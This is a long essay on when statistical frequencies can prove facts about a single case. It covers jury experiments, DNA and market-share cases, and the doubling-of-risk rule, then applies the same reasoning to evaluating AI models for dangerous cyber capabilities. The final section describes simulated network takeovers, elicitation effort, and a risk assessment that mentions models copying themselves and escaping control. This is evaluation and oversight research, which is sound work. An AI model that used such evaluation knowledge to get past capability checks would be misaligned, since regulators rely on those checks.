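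In a separate experiment with 72 students, Niedermeier told some of them beforehand how a second vehicle can obscure tyre tracks. Of those he told, 24 per cent held the company liable, compared with 39 per cent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Those he told also put the probability that it was a blue bus at 62 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the others. So imagining an alternative sometimes also lowers the probability people assign, as a threshold model would allow.

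### Probability as one influence among several

Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes (2012), in *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making*, ran five experiments to separate what changes a juror's probability estimate from what changes only the verdict. They reproduced the Wells effect, and in another experiment a base rate and a witness of known reliability led to very similar probability estimates but radically different verdicts. When they made the evidence more or less informative, both the estimates and the verdicts changed, and the change in the estimates accounted for the change in the verdicts. Jurors therefore use probability as one of several considerations.

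Another influence on verdicts does not look like a reasonable demand for better evidence. Arkes and colleagues added a witness whose testimony was worthless as a guide to which company was responsible, and this significantly affected participants' verdicts without changing their probability estimates. The result makes it harder for critics of statistical verdicts to treat the traffic group's reluctance as a sign that jurors recognise something a probability leaves out.

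Participants in three of the experiments also rated how much they agreed that it is unfair to blame the company without proof that it hit the dog, and that saying what is likely is not enough. Those who agreed tended to find for the company. This might reflect a moral objection like Wasserman's, that a verdict should not rest on what others do. However, agreeing with the statement is so close to finding for the company that the correlation explains little.

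The reluctance also seems to weaken as the probability rises. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018), in *Lottery judgments*, describe a follow-up to Wells's study by Wright and colleagues (1996), in which mock jurors were significantly more willing to rely on statistics when the probability was much higher. This is hard to reconcile with theories on which no frequency, however high, is enough, because raising the probability should have made little difference if people shared that view. It fits better with Steele and Colyvan's suggestion that people doubt the model behind the number, since they can discount a higher number further before it falls below one half.

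### Lottery tickets, zebras and soil

Enoch and colleagues claimed that statistical evidence makes people hesitate over lottery tickets as it does over verdicts. Friedman and Turri tested this in *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*, using short stories in which a character forms a true belief and readers say whether she "knows" it or "only believes" it. In one story, Abigail sees a man with a lottery ticket and correctly tells her son that it is a losing ticket. Only 11 per cent of readers said she knew this. In another, she sees a striped animal at a zoo and says it is a real zebra, although her son suggests it might be a painted mule. Here 78 per cent said she knew.

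The difference between the stories remained when Friedman and Turri counted only readers who said that Abigail's belief was justified and that there was some chance of error, so neither doubts about justification nor the chance of error explains why readers denied her knowledge of the ticket. The difference was smaller, but still present, when both stories gave the character the same information. Ellen learns that the mafia has rigged a lottery, leaving outsiders a one in ten million chance of winning, and correctly concludes that her ticket lost. The share of readers who said that she knew was 14 per cent when she relied on the odds and 35 per cent when she relied on the rigging.

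Friedman and Turri think that people distrust conclusions about an individual drawn from facts about a group. They compared a device that tests Luigi's own soil with one that lists figures for the region. Each gave a one in ten million chance that the soil was of a certain made-up type. When a device had tested his soil, 48 per cent of readers said Luigi knew it was not of that type, compared with 27 per cent when a device had listed regional figures. In three further stories, where the probability was 99 per cent, testing the particular object raised the share who said "knows" from 49 to 68 per cent for a plant and from 42 to 61 per cent for a beret, but made no significant difference for an ancient bowl.

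These later figures also vary widely with the example. Almost nobody granted knowledge in the lottery story, but about half did when the only evidence was that 99 per cent of similar plants or bowls had the feature in question. Readers of the lottery story may have been thinking about the one ticket that has to win. If so, lottery examples make people seem more distrustful of statistics than they generally are, and Prisoner, which always includes one innocent man, may do the same.

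Ebert, Smith and Durbach asked people in a survey whether a man called Harry is justified in believing that his lottery ticket has lost. Most said yes even when Harry knew only that his odds of winning were one in 14 million, but more said yes when he had seen the winning numbers on the news. In a third version, Harry learns that newsreaders give the wrong results one time in a million.

| Harry's evidence | Said that his belief was justified | Totally confident, among those who said so |
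|---|---:|---:|
| The odds | 83% | 44% |
| The news | 96% | 85% |
| The news, with a stated error rate | 89% | 52% |

The last row gives some support to Shaviro's suspicion that people prefer witnesses partly because their risk of error has no number attached. When the news was given a numerical risk of error, people's confidence in it fell most of the way to their confidence in the odds. But this cannot fully explain the Wells effect, because two thirds of the jurors relied on the attendant even though his 20 per cent error rate was stated.

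The survey's results are also awkward for one of its authors, Martin Smith, who proposed normic support and denies that the odds alone can justify the belief that a ticket has lost. Some philosophers had suggested that people who disagree are confusing "it has lost" with "it has very likely lost". Ebert and colleagues therefore asked some participants about the second claim first, to draw attention to the difference. This had no detectable effect. Across all three kinds of evidence, 88 per cent of these participants called the belief that the ticket had lost justified, compared with 90 per cent of the others.

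### From mock jurors to courts

Ross describes the philosophers' judgements about these cases as "empirically vindicated" by the Wells effect. The experiments confirm that many other people share the reaction, including judges, whom Friedman and Turri say Wells also tested. They don't show that the reaction is correct, because many people can make the same mistake. Most of Thompson and Schumann's participants, for example, accepted at least one fallacious argument. The experiments do rule out the easiest way to dismiss the reaction, which is to call it a mistake in arithmetic. A probabilist who thinks it is a bias has to say that people work out the probability correctly and then fail to act on it.

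The mock jurors also had a much simpler task than real ones. They read about a page of text and gave individual verdicts without hearing a witness or deliberating. They were often students earning course credit. They could not ask why nobody had checked the Grey Bus Company's schedule. Real juries also don't often decide a case like this, because a judge can direct a verdict first, as in *Smith*. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what people think about such verdicts than of what happens in court.

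If Nesson is right that verdicts deter only when the public accepts them, even a mistaken public reaction to statistical evidence would give courts a reason for caution. His argument depends on whether people would accept a court's verdict against the company, but the bus experiments asked participants how they would decide the case themselves. Someone who would not rule against the company might still accept a court's decision to do so.

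## Which statistics courts accept as proof

Judges, unlike mock jurors, have to give reasons when they reject a statistic, and those reasons tend to be narrower than the general rule many readers take from *Smith v. Rapid Transit*. Some courts have rejected figures that were unsound or that a party could easily have improved. Others have upheld criminal convictions that depended almost entirely on a frequency.

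### A blonde ponytail and a yellow car

On 18 June 1964, someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young woman with blonde hair running away. John Bass, who was at the end of the alley, saw a woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. The police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who broadly fitted the description. But Brooks could not identify Janet, and Bass had been unsure of Malcolm at a police line-up.

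The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, under which the probability that independent events all happen is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then supplied the figures himself. He assumed that one car in ten is partly yellow, one man in four has a moustache, one Black man in ten has a beard, one young woman in ten has a ponytail, one in three is blonde, and one couple in a thousand is interracial. The product is one in 12 million. He told the jury that his estimates were conservative and that the real figure was "something like one in a billion". The jury convicted both defendants.

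Malcolm appealed, and the California Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968), in an opinion by Justice Sullivan. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of his six probabilities or that the features were independent. Most men with beards also have moustaches, for example. If all of them did, correcting for that overlap alone would change the combined probability from one in 12 million to one in 3 million.

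Sullivan added that no calculation could show that the witnesses had described the robbers correctly, since the driver might have worn a false beard. Even if they had, a second couple might fit the description, and he estimated the probability of that in an appendix. Suppose that 12 million couples could have been at the scene, and that each has a one in 12 million chance of fitting. The probability that exactly one fits is about 0.37, and the probability that more than one does is about 0.26. The witnesses saw one such couple, so we know that at least one fits. The probability of a second couple is therefore 0.26 divided by 0.63, the probability that at least one fits, or about 0.42.

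The statisticians Fairley and Mosteller later examined this model. Its result depends heavily on the number of couples, which Sullivan gave only as "in excess of several million". With 3 million couples, the probability of a second matching couple falls to about 0.12. The prosecutor's conclusion was wrong on either assumption. He had implied that the chance of the Collinses' innocence was one in 12 million. Without other evidence, that chance would be one half with 12 million other couples and 0.2 with 3 million.

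*Collins* gives little support to the claim that the law rejects bare statistics, because the prosecution had other evidence. Bass identified Malcolm at the trial, Malcolm had run out of his back door when the police arrived, and he had paid $35 in fines the day after the robbery although the couple had very little money. Sullivan also wrote that he saw "no inherent incompatibility" between law and mathematics. His broader worry was that jurors would give a number too much weight, because nobody can quantify the chance that a witness is lying or mistaken. That worry is a reason to be careful about which numbers a jury hears, but it doesn't settle whether a sound number could ever be enough.

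### A puddle of soap

In 1993 Dolores Howard slipped on liquid soap in a Wal-Mart store in Illinois, and a jury awarded her $18,750. Nobody knew who had spilled the soap or how long it had been there, so the verdict could stand only if an employee had probably spilled it. She fell in the morning, when employees stocked the shelves, but a customer could have knocked a container down. Nobody found the container, and Howard argued that a customer was unlikely to have bought a leaking one or put it in her cart.

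In the Seventh Circuit's *Howard v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (1998), Judge Posner upheld the verdict for Howard, although he thought the probabilities favoured her "only by a hair's breadth". He then had to explain why a pedestrian hit by a bus should lose with an equally slight advantage, if her only evidence is that Company A owns 51 per cent of the buses on the road. Like Kaye, he attributed the intuition that she should lose to the missing evidence, which lowers the probability below 51 per cent if she may be hiding something. He added that if she never looked for more evidence, a court should not spend public money, perhaps $10,000, on a trial she has done nothing to prepare for. Neither point counted against Howard, because nothing suggested that she was holding evidence back and her claim was too small to justify a fuller investigation.

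Posner's suspicion about hidden evidence explains the 51 per cent case better than the usual Blue Bus case, where the figure is 80 per cent. At 51 per cent, slight suspicion is enough, because the absence of further evidence defeats the claim at any likelihood ratio below 0.96. At 80 per cent, the ratio must be below 0.25. His argument about public money applies at any percentage, but a plaintiff can answer it by showing that she investigated and found nothing.

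Posner also denied that *Kaminsky v. Hertz*, a 1979 Michigan decision, had accepted bare statistics as proof. A truck with a Hertz logo had caused the accident, and Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks, but Posner said other evidence also pointed to Hertz. Howard's evidence also went beyond a bare frequency. Nobody found a broken container, and an employee who broke one while stocking shelves would probably have taken it away.

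### A match in a database

When a DNA profile from a crime scene matches a stranger in a police database, the case against him may depend almost entirely on how rare the profile is. Suppose that, before the test, the defendant and ten million other people were all equally likely to have left the sample. If one person in a million has the profile, about ten of the others will match as well. The defendant is one of about 11 people who match, so the probability that he left the sample is about one in 11. The table gives the result for rarer profiles.

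| Chance that an unrelated person matches | Expected matches among ten million others | Probability that the defendant left the sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| One in a million | 10 | 0.09 |
| One in a billion | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| One in a quintillion (a billion billion) | 0.00000000001 | Almost exactly 1 |

These figures take account only of coincidence between unrelated people, and leave out the risk of a laboratory mistake, which can matter far more.

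Searching a database increases the chance of a coincidental match. The search that found John Puckett covered 338,000 profiles, each with a one in 1.1 million chance of matching by coincidence, so it had about a one in four chance of finding somebody even if the killer was not in the database. Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA "Match" Statistics* complains that most jurors never hear about this risk. It reports that in *People v. Nelson* (2008) the California Supreme Court held that the rarity of the profile remains relevant after a search.

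The court was right about that, because the one in four figure is not the chance that the man the police found is innocent. To estimate that chance, a jury needs to know how many other people could have left the sample, and the database search slightly reduces that number. If one million of the ten million others were in the database and did not match, about nine coincidental matches remain outside it, and the probability that the defendant is the source rises from one in 11 to one in ten.

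### DNA and nothing else in England

In 1996 English judges thought that a DNA match needed some support from other evidence. Lord Justice Phillips (1996), in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, discussed a profile that about 26 men in the United Kingdom would share. With no other evidence, the defendant has only a one in 26 chance of being the source. But Phillips thought that a "comparatively slight nexus" with the crime would probably satisfy a jury, because it was very unlikely that two of the 26 had been nearby. If other evidence limits the possible sources to a town with one thousandth of the country's men, the expected number of other matches there is 0.025, and the probability that the defendant is the source is about 98 per cent. Phillips also foresaw a profile so distinctive that it would prove guilt "without any other evidence", though he did not think science had produced one yet.

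In the Court of Appeal's decision in *Regina v Doheny and Adams* (1996), Lord Justice Phillips suggested telling jurors roughly how many men would match the DNA profile and asking whether they were sure that the defendant was the one who left the stain. This is close to applying Bayes' rule by counting. Another panel of the court had objected to jurors using the formula that April in *Regina v Adams* (1996), which involved a different Adams. The panel doubted that twelve jurors who disagreed about each piece of evidence could apply the rule together.

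For some years the courts threw out cases in which DNA was the only evidence. In *Regina v Lashley* (2000), the only evidence linking Lashley to the crime was DNA on a cigarette, which would have matched between seven and ten men in the country. The court held that the judge should have stopped the trial. On those figures, the chance that Lashley had smoked the cigarette was between 10 and 14 per cent, so a probability threshold would have given the same result.

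A threshold does not explain the Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Watters* (2000) so easily. Robert Watters's DNA matched cigarette ends from several burglaries in Birmingham. For four of them, an expert put the chance of a false match at one in 86 million if he had no close relatives, but at one in 267 if he had two brothers. He did have two brothers, and the police had arrested one of them over the burglaries but released him without taking a sample. If one of the three brothers smoked the cigarettes, and each was equally likely to be the smoker before the DNA result was considered, the probability that it was Watters would be above 99 per cent after the match.

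Lord Justice Kay accepted that the odds were "substantially in favour" of the police having charged the right brother, but held that a jury could not be sure. Later tests lowered the estimated chance that a brother would share the profile to one in 29,000, but he still refused to order a retrial. He also denied that any particular figure makes a case strong enough to go to a jury. His decision is easier to defend as a response to missing evidence, because the police could have taken samples from both brothers.

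The requirement that other evidence support a DNA match later weakened. In *Regina v FNC* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a defendant might have a case to answer on DNA evidence alone. A man had assaulted a woman and left semen on her clothing. More than ten years later, the police arrested FNC for something else and found that his profile matched, with a one in a billion chance of coincidence. Whoever left the semen had committed the crime, so the only doubt was whether it was FNC's.

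In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), the Court of Appeal applied the same approach to a less direct trace. A robber had opened the driver's door of Janice Carr's car and attacked her. The main DNA profile on the door handle matched Jonathan Tsekiri, and the chance of a coincidental match was again one in a billion. Carr did not identify him, and her description could have fitted thousands of men in south London. The court treated the DNA as the only evidence connecting him with the robbery at the close of the prosecution case, and upheld his conviction. It added that the jury could also consider his failure to testify.

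In *Tsekiri*, the court listed factors that matter when the prosecution relies on DNA found on an object, including whether the offender must have touched the object, how easily somebody could have moved it there, whether the defendant has a plausible innocent explanation, and whether his DNA could have reached it through another person. In *R v Robert Ogden* (2013), the court had held that a one in a billion DNA match with blood on a scarf should not have gone to a jury without other evidence. The judges in *Tsekiri* confined that decision to its facts. In *Ogden*, the scarf had been destroyed before anyone tested its second bloodstain, and there was no evidence that the burglar had bled.

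As the table shows, a match to a one-in-a-billion profile gives a probability of 0.99 that the defendant left the sample if ten million other people could have left it. The probability of guilt is the same in Prisoner, where most philosophers think a court should acquit.

### Skin under the fingernails

American courts have gone at least as far. In 1980 someone strangled a 22-year-old woman in her Missouri apartment. In 2003 investigators tested material from under her fingernails, and it matched Dawud Abdelmalik's profile in the state database. A new sample from him confirmed the match. The profile would occur once in a quintillion people. The fingernail material contained more than eight times as much DNA as a person can transfer through casual contact with an object. It also contained blood and tissue, as one would expect if she had scratched her attacker.

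In *State v. Abdelmalik* (2008), the Missouri Court of Appeals held that the DNA evidence was enough for a conviction. It cited earlier American decisions that DNA alone can be sufficient, including one from New York in which the chance of a coincidental match was one in 500 million. There was a little other evidence against Abdelmalik, who had worked within a mile of the apartment and told the police that the building looked familiar. But the court based its ruling on the DNA, considering where the material was, how much there was and what it consisted of, as well as the quintillion figure for a coincidental match.

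In *State of Missouri v. Samuel A. Freeman*, the defendant agreed that the DNA on toilet paper found under a murdered woman's body was his. He argued that it could have got there innocently because they had spent the evening at the same club. No match statistic, however small, could have settled how the DNA got there. An appeal court accepted his argument, but the state's Supreme Court upheld the conviction because an innocent transfer required an unlikely series of events and other evidence also pointed to him.

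Many people would therefore say that these cases do not involve naked statistics. Abdelmalik's skin was under the victim's fingernails because she had scratched him, so it was trace evidence. On this view, the quintillion figure only measures how reliably the trace identifies the person who left it, as an accuracy rate does for a witness, and it supplies the denominator of the likelihood ratio. By contrast, the size of a bus fleet does not measure the reliability of anything the accident left behind.

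Martin Smith disagrees because he requires normic support. The crime explains why there was DNA at the scene, but a court must still rely on a frequency to link that DNA to the defendant. If an innocent man shared the profile by chance, that would need no more explanation than the bus being red in the Blue Bus case. This argument is persuasive for a one in a million profile, when about ten other people would match. It is much harder to accept for a one in a quintillion profile, when the expected number of coincidental matches among everyone now alive is less than one in 100 million. Smith can reply, as he does about lotteries, that improbability alone does not call for explanation. The courts that have upheld convictions on DNA alone have not drawn his distinction.

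### Payment by market share

Thomson took the names in her hunting example from *Summers v. Tice*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1948. Two hunters had carelessly fired toward a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The court held each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot was not his.

Judith Sindell, who sued over the drug DES in the same state, had a harder case. About 200 companies had made the drug and she had not sued them all, so the maker of her mother's pills might not have been a defendant. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the majority allowed her claim if she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

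The court did not find that any company had probably made the product that injured the plaintiff. If it had treated market share as ordinary proof of identity, a company with more than half the market would have paid all the damages and the others nothing. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had no part in the injury. The majority, like Ross, cared more about each company's total payments.

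New York went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). Its highest court set each company's liability by its share of the national market, because it based liability on the risk each had created for the public. A company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay its share even if it could prove that it had not made the plaintiff's pills.

The supreme courts of Missouri (1984), Iowa (1986) and Illinois (1990) refused to adopt market-share liability. They required a plaintiff to show which company had made the product that harmed her, and Iowa's court thought that such a change was a matter for the legislature. They disagreed with the courts of California and New York about who should bear the loss when nobody can identify the maker, but all five agreed that a market share does not identify the maker.

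### More than twice the risk

Courts are more willing to use a frequency to decide what caused an illness. Marilyn Havner took the morning sickness drug Bendectin while pregnant, and her daughter Kelly was born without fingers or a thumb on her right hand. Such defects also occur in children who were not exposed to the drug, so the Havners relied partly on epidemiology, the study of how often diseases and defects occur in groups of people.

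The relative risk, RR, is the frequency of a condition among people exposed to something, divided by its frequency among similar people who were not. If *b* cases would have occurred in the exposed group anyway, exposure raises the number to RR × *b*. The extra cases number (RR − 1) × *b*. If nothing distinguishes them from the others, the probability that exposure caused a given case is the extra cases divided by all the cases:

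probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR.

A relative risk of 3, as in Kaye's factory example, gives a probability of causation of two thirds, and a relative risk of 1.5 gives one third. The probability is one half when the relative risk is 2, so a plaintiff who has no other evidence needs a relative risk above 2 to meet the civil standard. Lawyers call this the doubling-of-risk rule. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, quotes the US courts' 1994 manual on scientific evidence, which derived the same threshold from the "50% plus standard".

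The formula assumes that the exposure caused the difference between the groups, that the estimate is precise enough to rely on, that the plaintiff resembles the people in the study, and that the exposure only adds cases. The last assumption fails if, for example, 100 people in a group would have become ill anyway, and a drug prevents 50 of those illnesses but causes 150 others. The total rises to 200, so the relative risk is 2 and the formula gives a probability of one half, although the drug caused three quarters of the cases. An exposure may also make people ill five years earlier than they otherwise would have been, which harms them, but the formula counts their illnesses as cases that would have occurred anyway. A study that only compares totals cannot rule out either possibility.

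In *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Havner* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court overturned a jury's verdict that Bendectin had caused Kelly Havner's injury because it considered the scientific evidence unreliable. The court connected the civil standard of proof with studies that show more than a doubling of the risk, but it also required plaintiffs to show that they resembled the people in the studies and to exclude other plausible causes with reasonable certainty. It said that a relative risk above 2 was not a litmus test. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes a federal appeals court that had required a relative risk above 2 in another Bendectin case two years earlier.

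Texas later made the requirement stricter. Leonel Garza, aged 71, had a 20-year history of heart disease and died of a heart attack less than a month after he started taking the painkiller Vioxx. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al* (2011), the Texas Supreme Court held that his family's evidence did not meet the requirements of *Havner*. According to vLex's *Texas Supreme Court Imposes Strict Standards Governing Use Of Epidemiological Evidence* (2011), a family in this position needs two independent studies that show a doubled risk for people in similar circumstances.

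English law treats mesothelioma, the cancer in the *Fairchild* case, differently. Enid Costello breathed some asbestos at work in a factory office and, like everyone in her area, a little in the ordinary air. The trial judge found that the factory had increased her risk of mesothelioma by 18 per cent. By the formula, the probability that the factory caused her cancer was 0.18 / 1.18, or about 15 per cent. Her estate still won in the UK Supreme Court in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), because the *Fairchild* exception makes a negligent defendant liable for materially increasing the risk of mesothelioma.

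The employer had asked the court to require proof of a doubled risk in cases with only one negligent defendant, and the court refused. Lord Phillips, who had given the 1996 judgment about DNA, said in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* that the doubling test does not apply when two agents act together to cause a disease. The test could still apply when one agent or the other must have been responsible. Lord Mance was more cautious about epidemiology generally. In a passage that *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Ltd* reprints, he left open whether epidemiology could ever prove a case by itself, but hoped it would do so only "in the rarest of cases".

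The two approaches can lead to opposite results for the same disease. In *Bostic*, the Texas Supreme Court (2014) set aside a verdict for a mesothelioma victim's family because they had not shown how much exposure would double the risk. The dissent called the majority's reasoning illogical, partly because scientists had shown that even low levels of asbestos can cause the disease. The English court, as with DES, decided the claim under a different rule about what the plaintiff has to prove, so its result does not depend on accepting 15 per cent as proof.

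### The time it takes to put on an apron

Workers at a Tyson Foods pork plant in Iowa claimed overtime pay for the minutes they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had kept no record of most of that time. An expert made 744 video observations and estimated average times of 18 minutes a day in two departments and about 21 minutes in a third. A second expert added these averages to each worker's recorded hours to see who had worked more than 40 hours a week.

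In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict of about $2.9 million for workers who relied on a study of the average time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Those averages could make a worker's claim succeed by raising his week above the 40-hour threshold for overtime. Someone with 39 recorded hours in a five-day week reaches 40.5 hours if he needs 18 minutes a day for gear, but only about 39.8 if he needs ten. Tyson objected that the workers wore different gear and took different amounts of time. Justice Kennedy reasoned that each worker could have used the same study if he had sued alone, because a 1946 precedent allowed workers to prove their hours by reasonable inference when their employer had failed to keep the records the law required. He declined to make a general rule for or against samples in class actions.

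The study was closer to the evidence from the four balloons in *Shonubi* than to the records of 117 other smugglers, because it measured work at the defendant's own plant. But it gave a group average, and it was the main evidence of how long most of the individual workers had taken. Tyson's failure to keep records also affects the fairness of the result, because a party that should have recorded the facts has weak grounds to object to an estimate. The Blue Bus company, by contrast, need not have done anything to make its buses hard to identify.

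### The pattern in the decisions

In most of these decisions, a frequency can support a verdict if it helps the court interpret something connected with the disputed event, and if the party relying on it could not reasonably have obtained better evidence. DNA from the crime meets the first condition, as do workforce figures in a discrimination case. The probability must also be high enough, which is why a DNA match with a door handle was sufficient in Tsekiri's case but a match with a cigarette was not in Lashley's. The second condition explains Posner's treatment of the buses, the scarf in *Ogden*, and the opposite result in *Tyson*, where the employer was responsible for the missing records. The DES and asbestos cases do not follow this pattern because the courts changed what the plaintiff had to prove.

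*Watters* fits only in part, because Kay relied on the missing samples but also thought that even the figure of one in 29,000 could not make a jury sure. This is hard to reconcile with *Tsekiri*, where ordinary uncertainty about how the DNA reached the door handle must have left more doubt than that.

The doubling-of-risk rule fits least well. A relative risk of 3 means that exposure caused two thirds of the cases in the exposed group, and usually nothing about a particular patient's illness shows whether it is one of them. A pedestrian injured by a bus in a town where two thirds of the buses are blue has the same kind of evidence and the same probability. Yet some American courts would let the patient's case go to a jury, while the pedestrian would probably lose under *Smith*. One difference is that the patient can usually prove that the defendant exposed her to the danger, whereas the pedestrian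 cannot show that the Blue Bus company had anything to do with her. That may justify treating the two defendants differently, but it does not make the patient's statistic any more informative about what caused her illness.

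## What evaluation results say about a particular AI model

AI developers also have to draw conclusions about a single case from frequencies. When they need to know whether a new model has a dangerous ability, they usually test it many times and count its successes, which is like asking a witness about the bus. If nobody has tested the model, they may have to go by what similar models can do, which is like looking up the size of the bus company's fleet.

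An evaluation is a set of tests that measure what a model can do or tends to do. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in the spring of 2026.

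A score also depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort used to bring out a model's full ability. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, defines the aim as measuring the full range of what a model can likely attain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers under the code should match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model. They might give it more computing time, write better prompts, connect it to other software or train it further.

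A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability, for example in cyber attack or weapons development, at which a law or a developer's policy requires extra measures. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The research organisation METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and did not believe it met that threshold. Somebody has to make this judgment about a particular model before the extra measures can apply to it.

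### Where a success rate comes from

A success rate offered as evidence about an AI model can come from many trials of that model. It can also come from a closely related model, such as an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) or another model built on the same base model. Or it can come from models that are similar only in how much computing power they took to train or how they score on general tests.

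The model's own results pass Thomson's test of causal connection, because if the model can attack a network, that ability explains its successes in the simulation. The results are a statistic, but so were the workforce figures that Thomson accepted as individualized evidence of discrimination. The results are also trace evidence, because the ability produced them and a model without that ability would probably have failed.

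If nine in ten models of similar size can carry out the attack, that figure is a base rate, and it stays true even if this model cannot. The comparison with Blue Bus is not exact, because the computing power used to train a model helps to cause its abilities, so Thomson might treat that training as forward-looking evidence, like the drunken party at Red Cab. Similarly, a general skill at programming might explain both a high score on general tests and an ability to break into networks. A base rate for models is therefore usually less naked than a bus company's share of the fleet, although it still includes no attempt by this model at the dangerous task.

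Base rates are least helpful when a model is unusual, which is also when a mistake may matter most. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cyber tests into an index and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. A prediction based only on earlier models would therefore have underestimated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities.

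A related model's results lie between the other two. Models that share a base model owe many of their abilities to the same training, so that training can cause both one model's successes and the other's ability. But later training can add an ability that the related model lacked. In AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the simulation The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be chance. But Epoch AI describes the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April as much stronger than the early checkpoint.

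METR relied partly on evidence about similar models when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. It had already found that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5-Thinking was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and escape control. It judged the new model to be an incremental improvement, with no changes to its architecture or training incentives that were critical to those risks. It also measured the new model's own performance, which provided a check on the assumption that little had changed. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* treats each version as a separate model when developers compare models, so two checkpoints count as two models.

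### Thirty-three successes in 60 trials

Suppose a policy sets its threshold at a 50 per cent success rate on a certain kind of cyber attack, and the model succeeds in 33 of 60 independent trials, or 55 per cent. The 50 per cent threshold is only an illustration. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, found that no major regulatory framework for AI specifies in measurable terms how much risk is acceptable.

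To turn this into a probability about the threshold, assume that before the trials every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After the trials, the probability of each possible rate *p* is proportional to

*p*³³ × (1 − *p*)²⁷.

About 78 per cent of the area under this curve lies above *p* = 0.5, so the probability that the model exceeds the threshold is about 0.78. The 55 per cent, by contrast, is an observed frequency. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests. It finds that 79 per cent of them relied mainly or entirely on the share of outcomes of one kind, such as passes, and criticises researchers for presenting such frequencies as probabilities of unsafe behaviour.

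Now suppose that nobody has tried the attack with this model, but that 9 in 10 comparable models exceed the threshold. The probability that this one does is 0.90. (If there are only ten comparable models in all, a uniform prior on the share that exceed the threshold gives 0.83, which is still higher than 0.78.)

The model's own results are the better kind of evidence but give the weaker number, as the witness's testimony did compared with the bus company's share of the fleet. A regulator who had to choose one figure today and wanted only to minimize mistakes should still prefer the 0.90. But regulators can often use both figures, and they can ask for more trials.

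The table shows what happens when they do. It combines the two kinds of evidence on the assumption that success rates are spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent for models above the threshold, and between 0 and 50 per cent for models below it.

| Evidence | Probability that the model exceeds 50 per cent |
|---|---:|
| 33 successes in 60 trials | 0.78 |
| 9 in 10 comparable models exceed it | 0.90 |
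| 33 successes in 60 trials, and the 9 in 10 | 0.97 |
| 27 successes in 60 trials, and the 9 in 10 | 0.72 |
| 330 successes in 600 trials | 0.99 |
| 270 successes in 600 trials, and the 9 in 10 | 0.06 |

The model failed more often than it succeeded, with 27 successes in 60 trials, but the base rate still makes it likely to be above the threshold. In the same way, the fleet figures outweighed the testimony of the witness who said "red". A court cannot rerun the accident, but testers can run another 540 trials. If the success rate stays at 45 per cent, the model's own results will then outweigh the base rate. Testing more of the comparable models would only make the figure of nine in ten more precise.

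The calculation also shows that an earlier checkpoint's results can be a poor guide to a later one. With a uniform prior, the early checkpoint's 3 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones give a probability of only 0.11 that its success rate is above one half. The newer checkpoint's 6 in 10 give 0.73. A tester who applied the early checkpoint's results to the newer one would have been fairly sure that the newer one's success rate was below one half.

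All these figures are valid only if the trials are independent, and tests often contain many versions of the same task. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of related trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 60 trials were ten attempts at each of six tasks, with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 32 independent trials. The probability that the model exceeds the threshold would then fall from 0.78 to roughly 0.71.

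### Successes with another explanation

A model's success on a test is evidence of an ability only to the extent that the ability explains the success. Thomson makes a similar point about Mrs Smith, whose impression that she saw a cab deserves less weight when more of the cars on the road are private cars disguised as cabs. A model that lacks an ability can likewise appear to have it, for several reasons.

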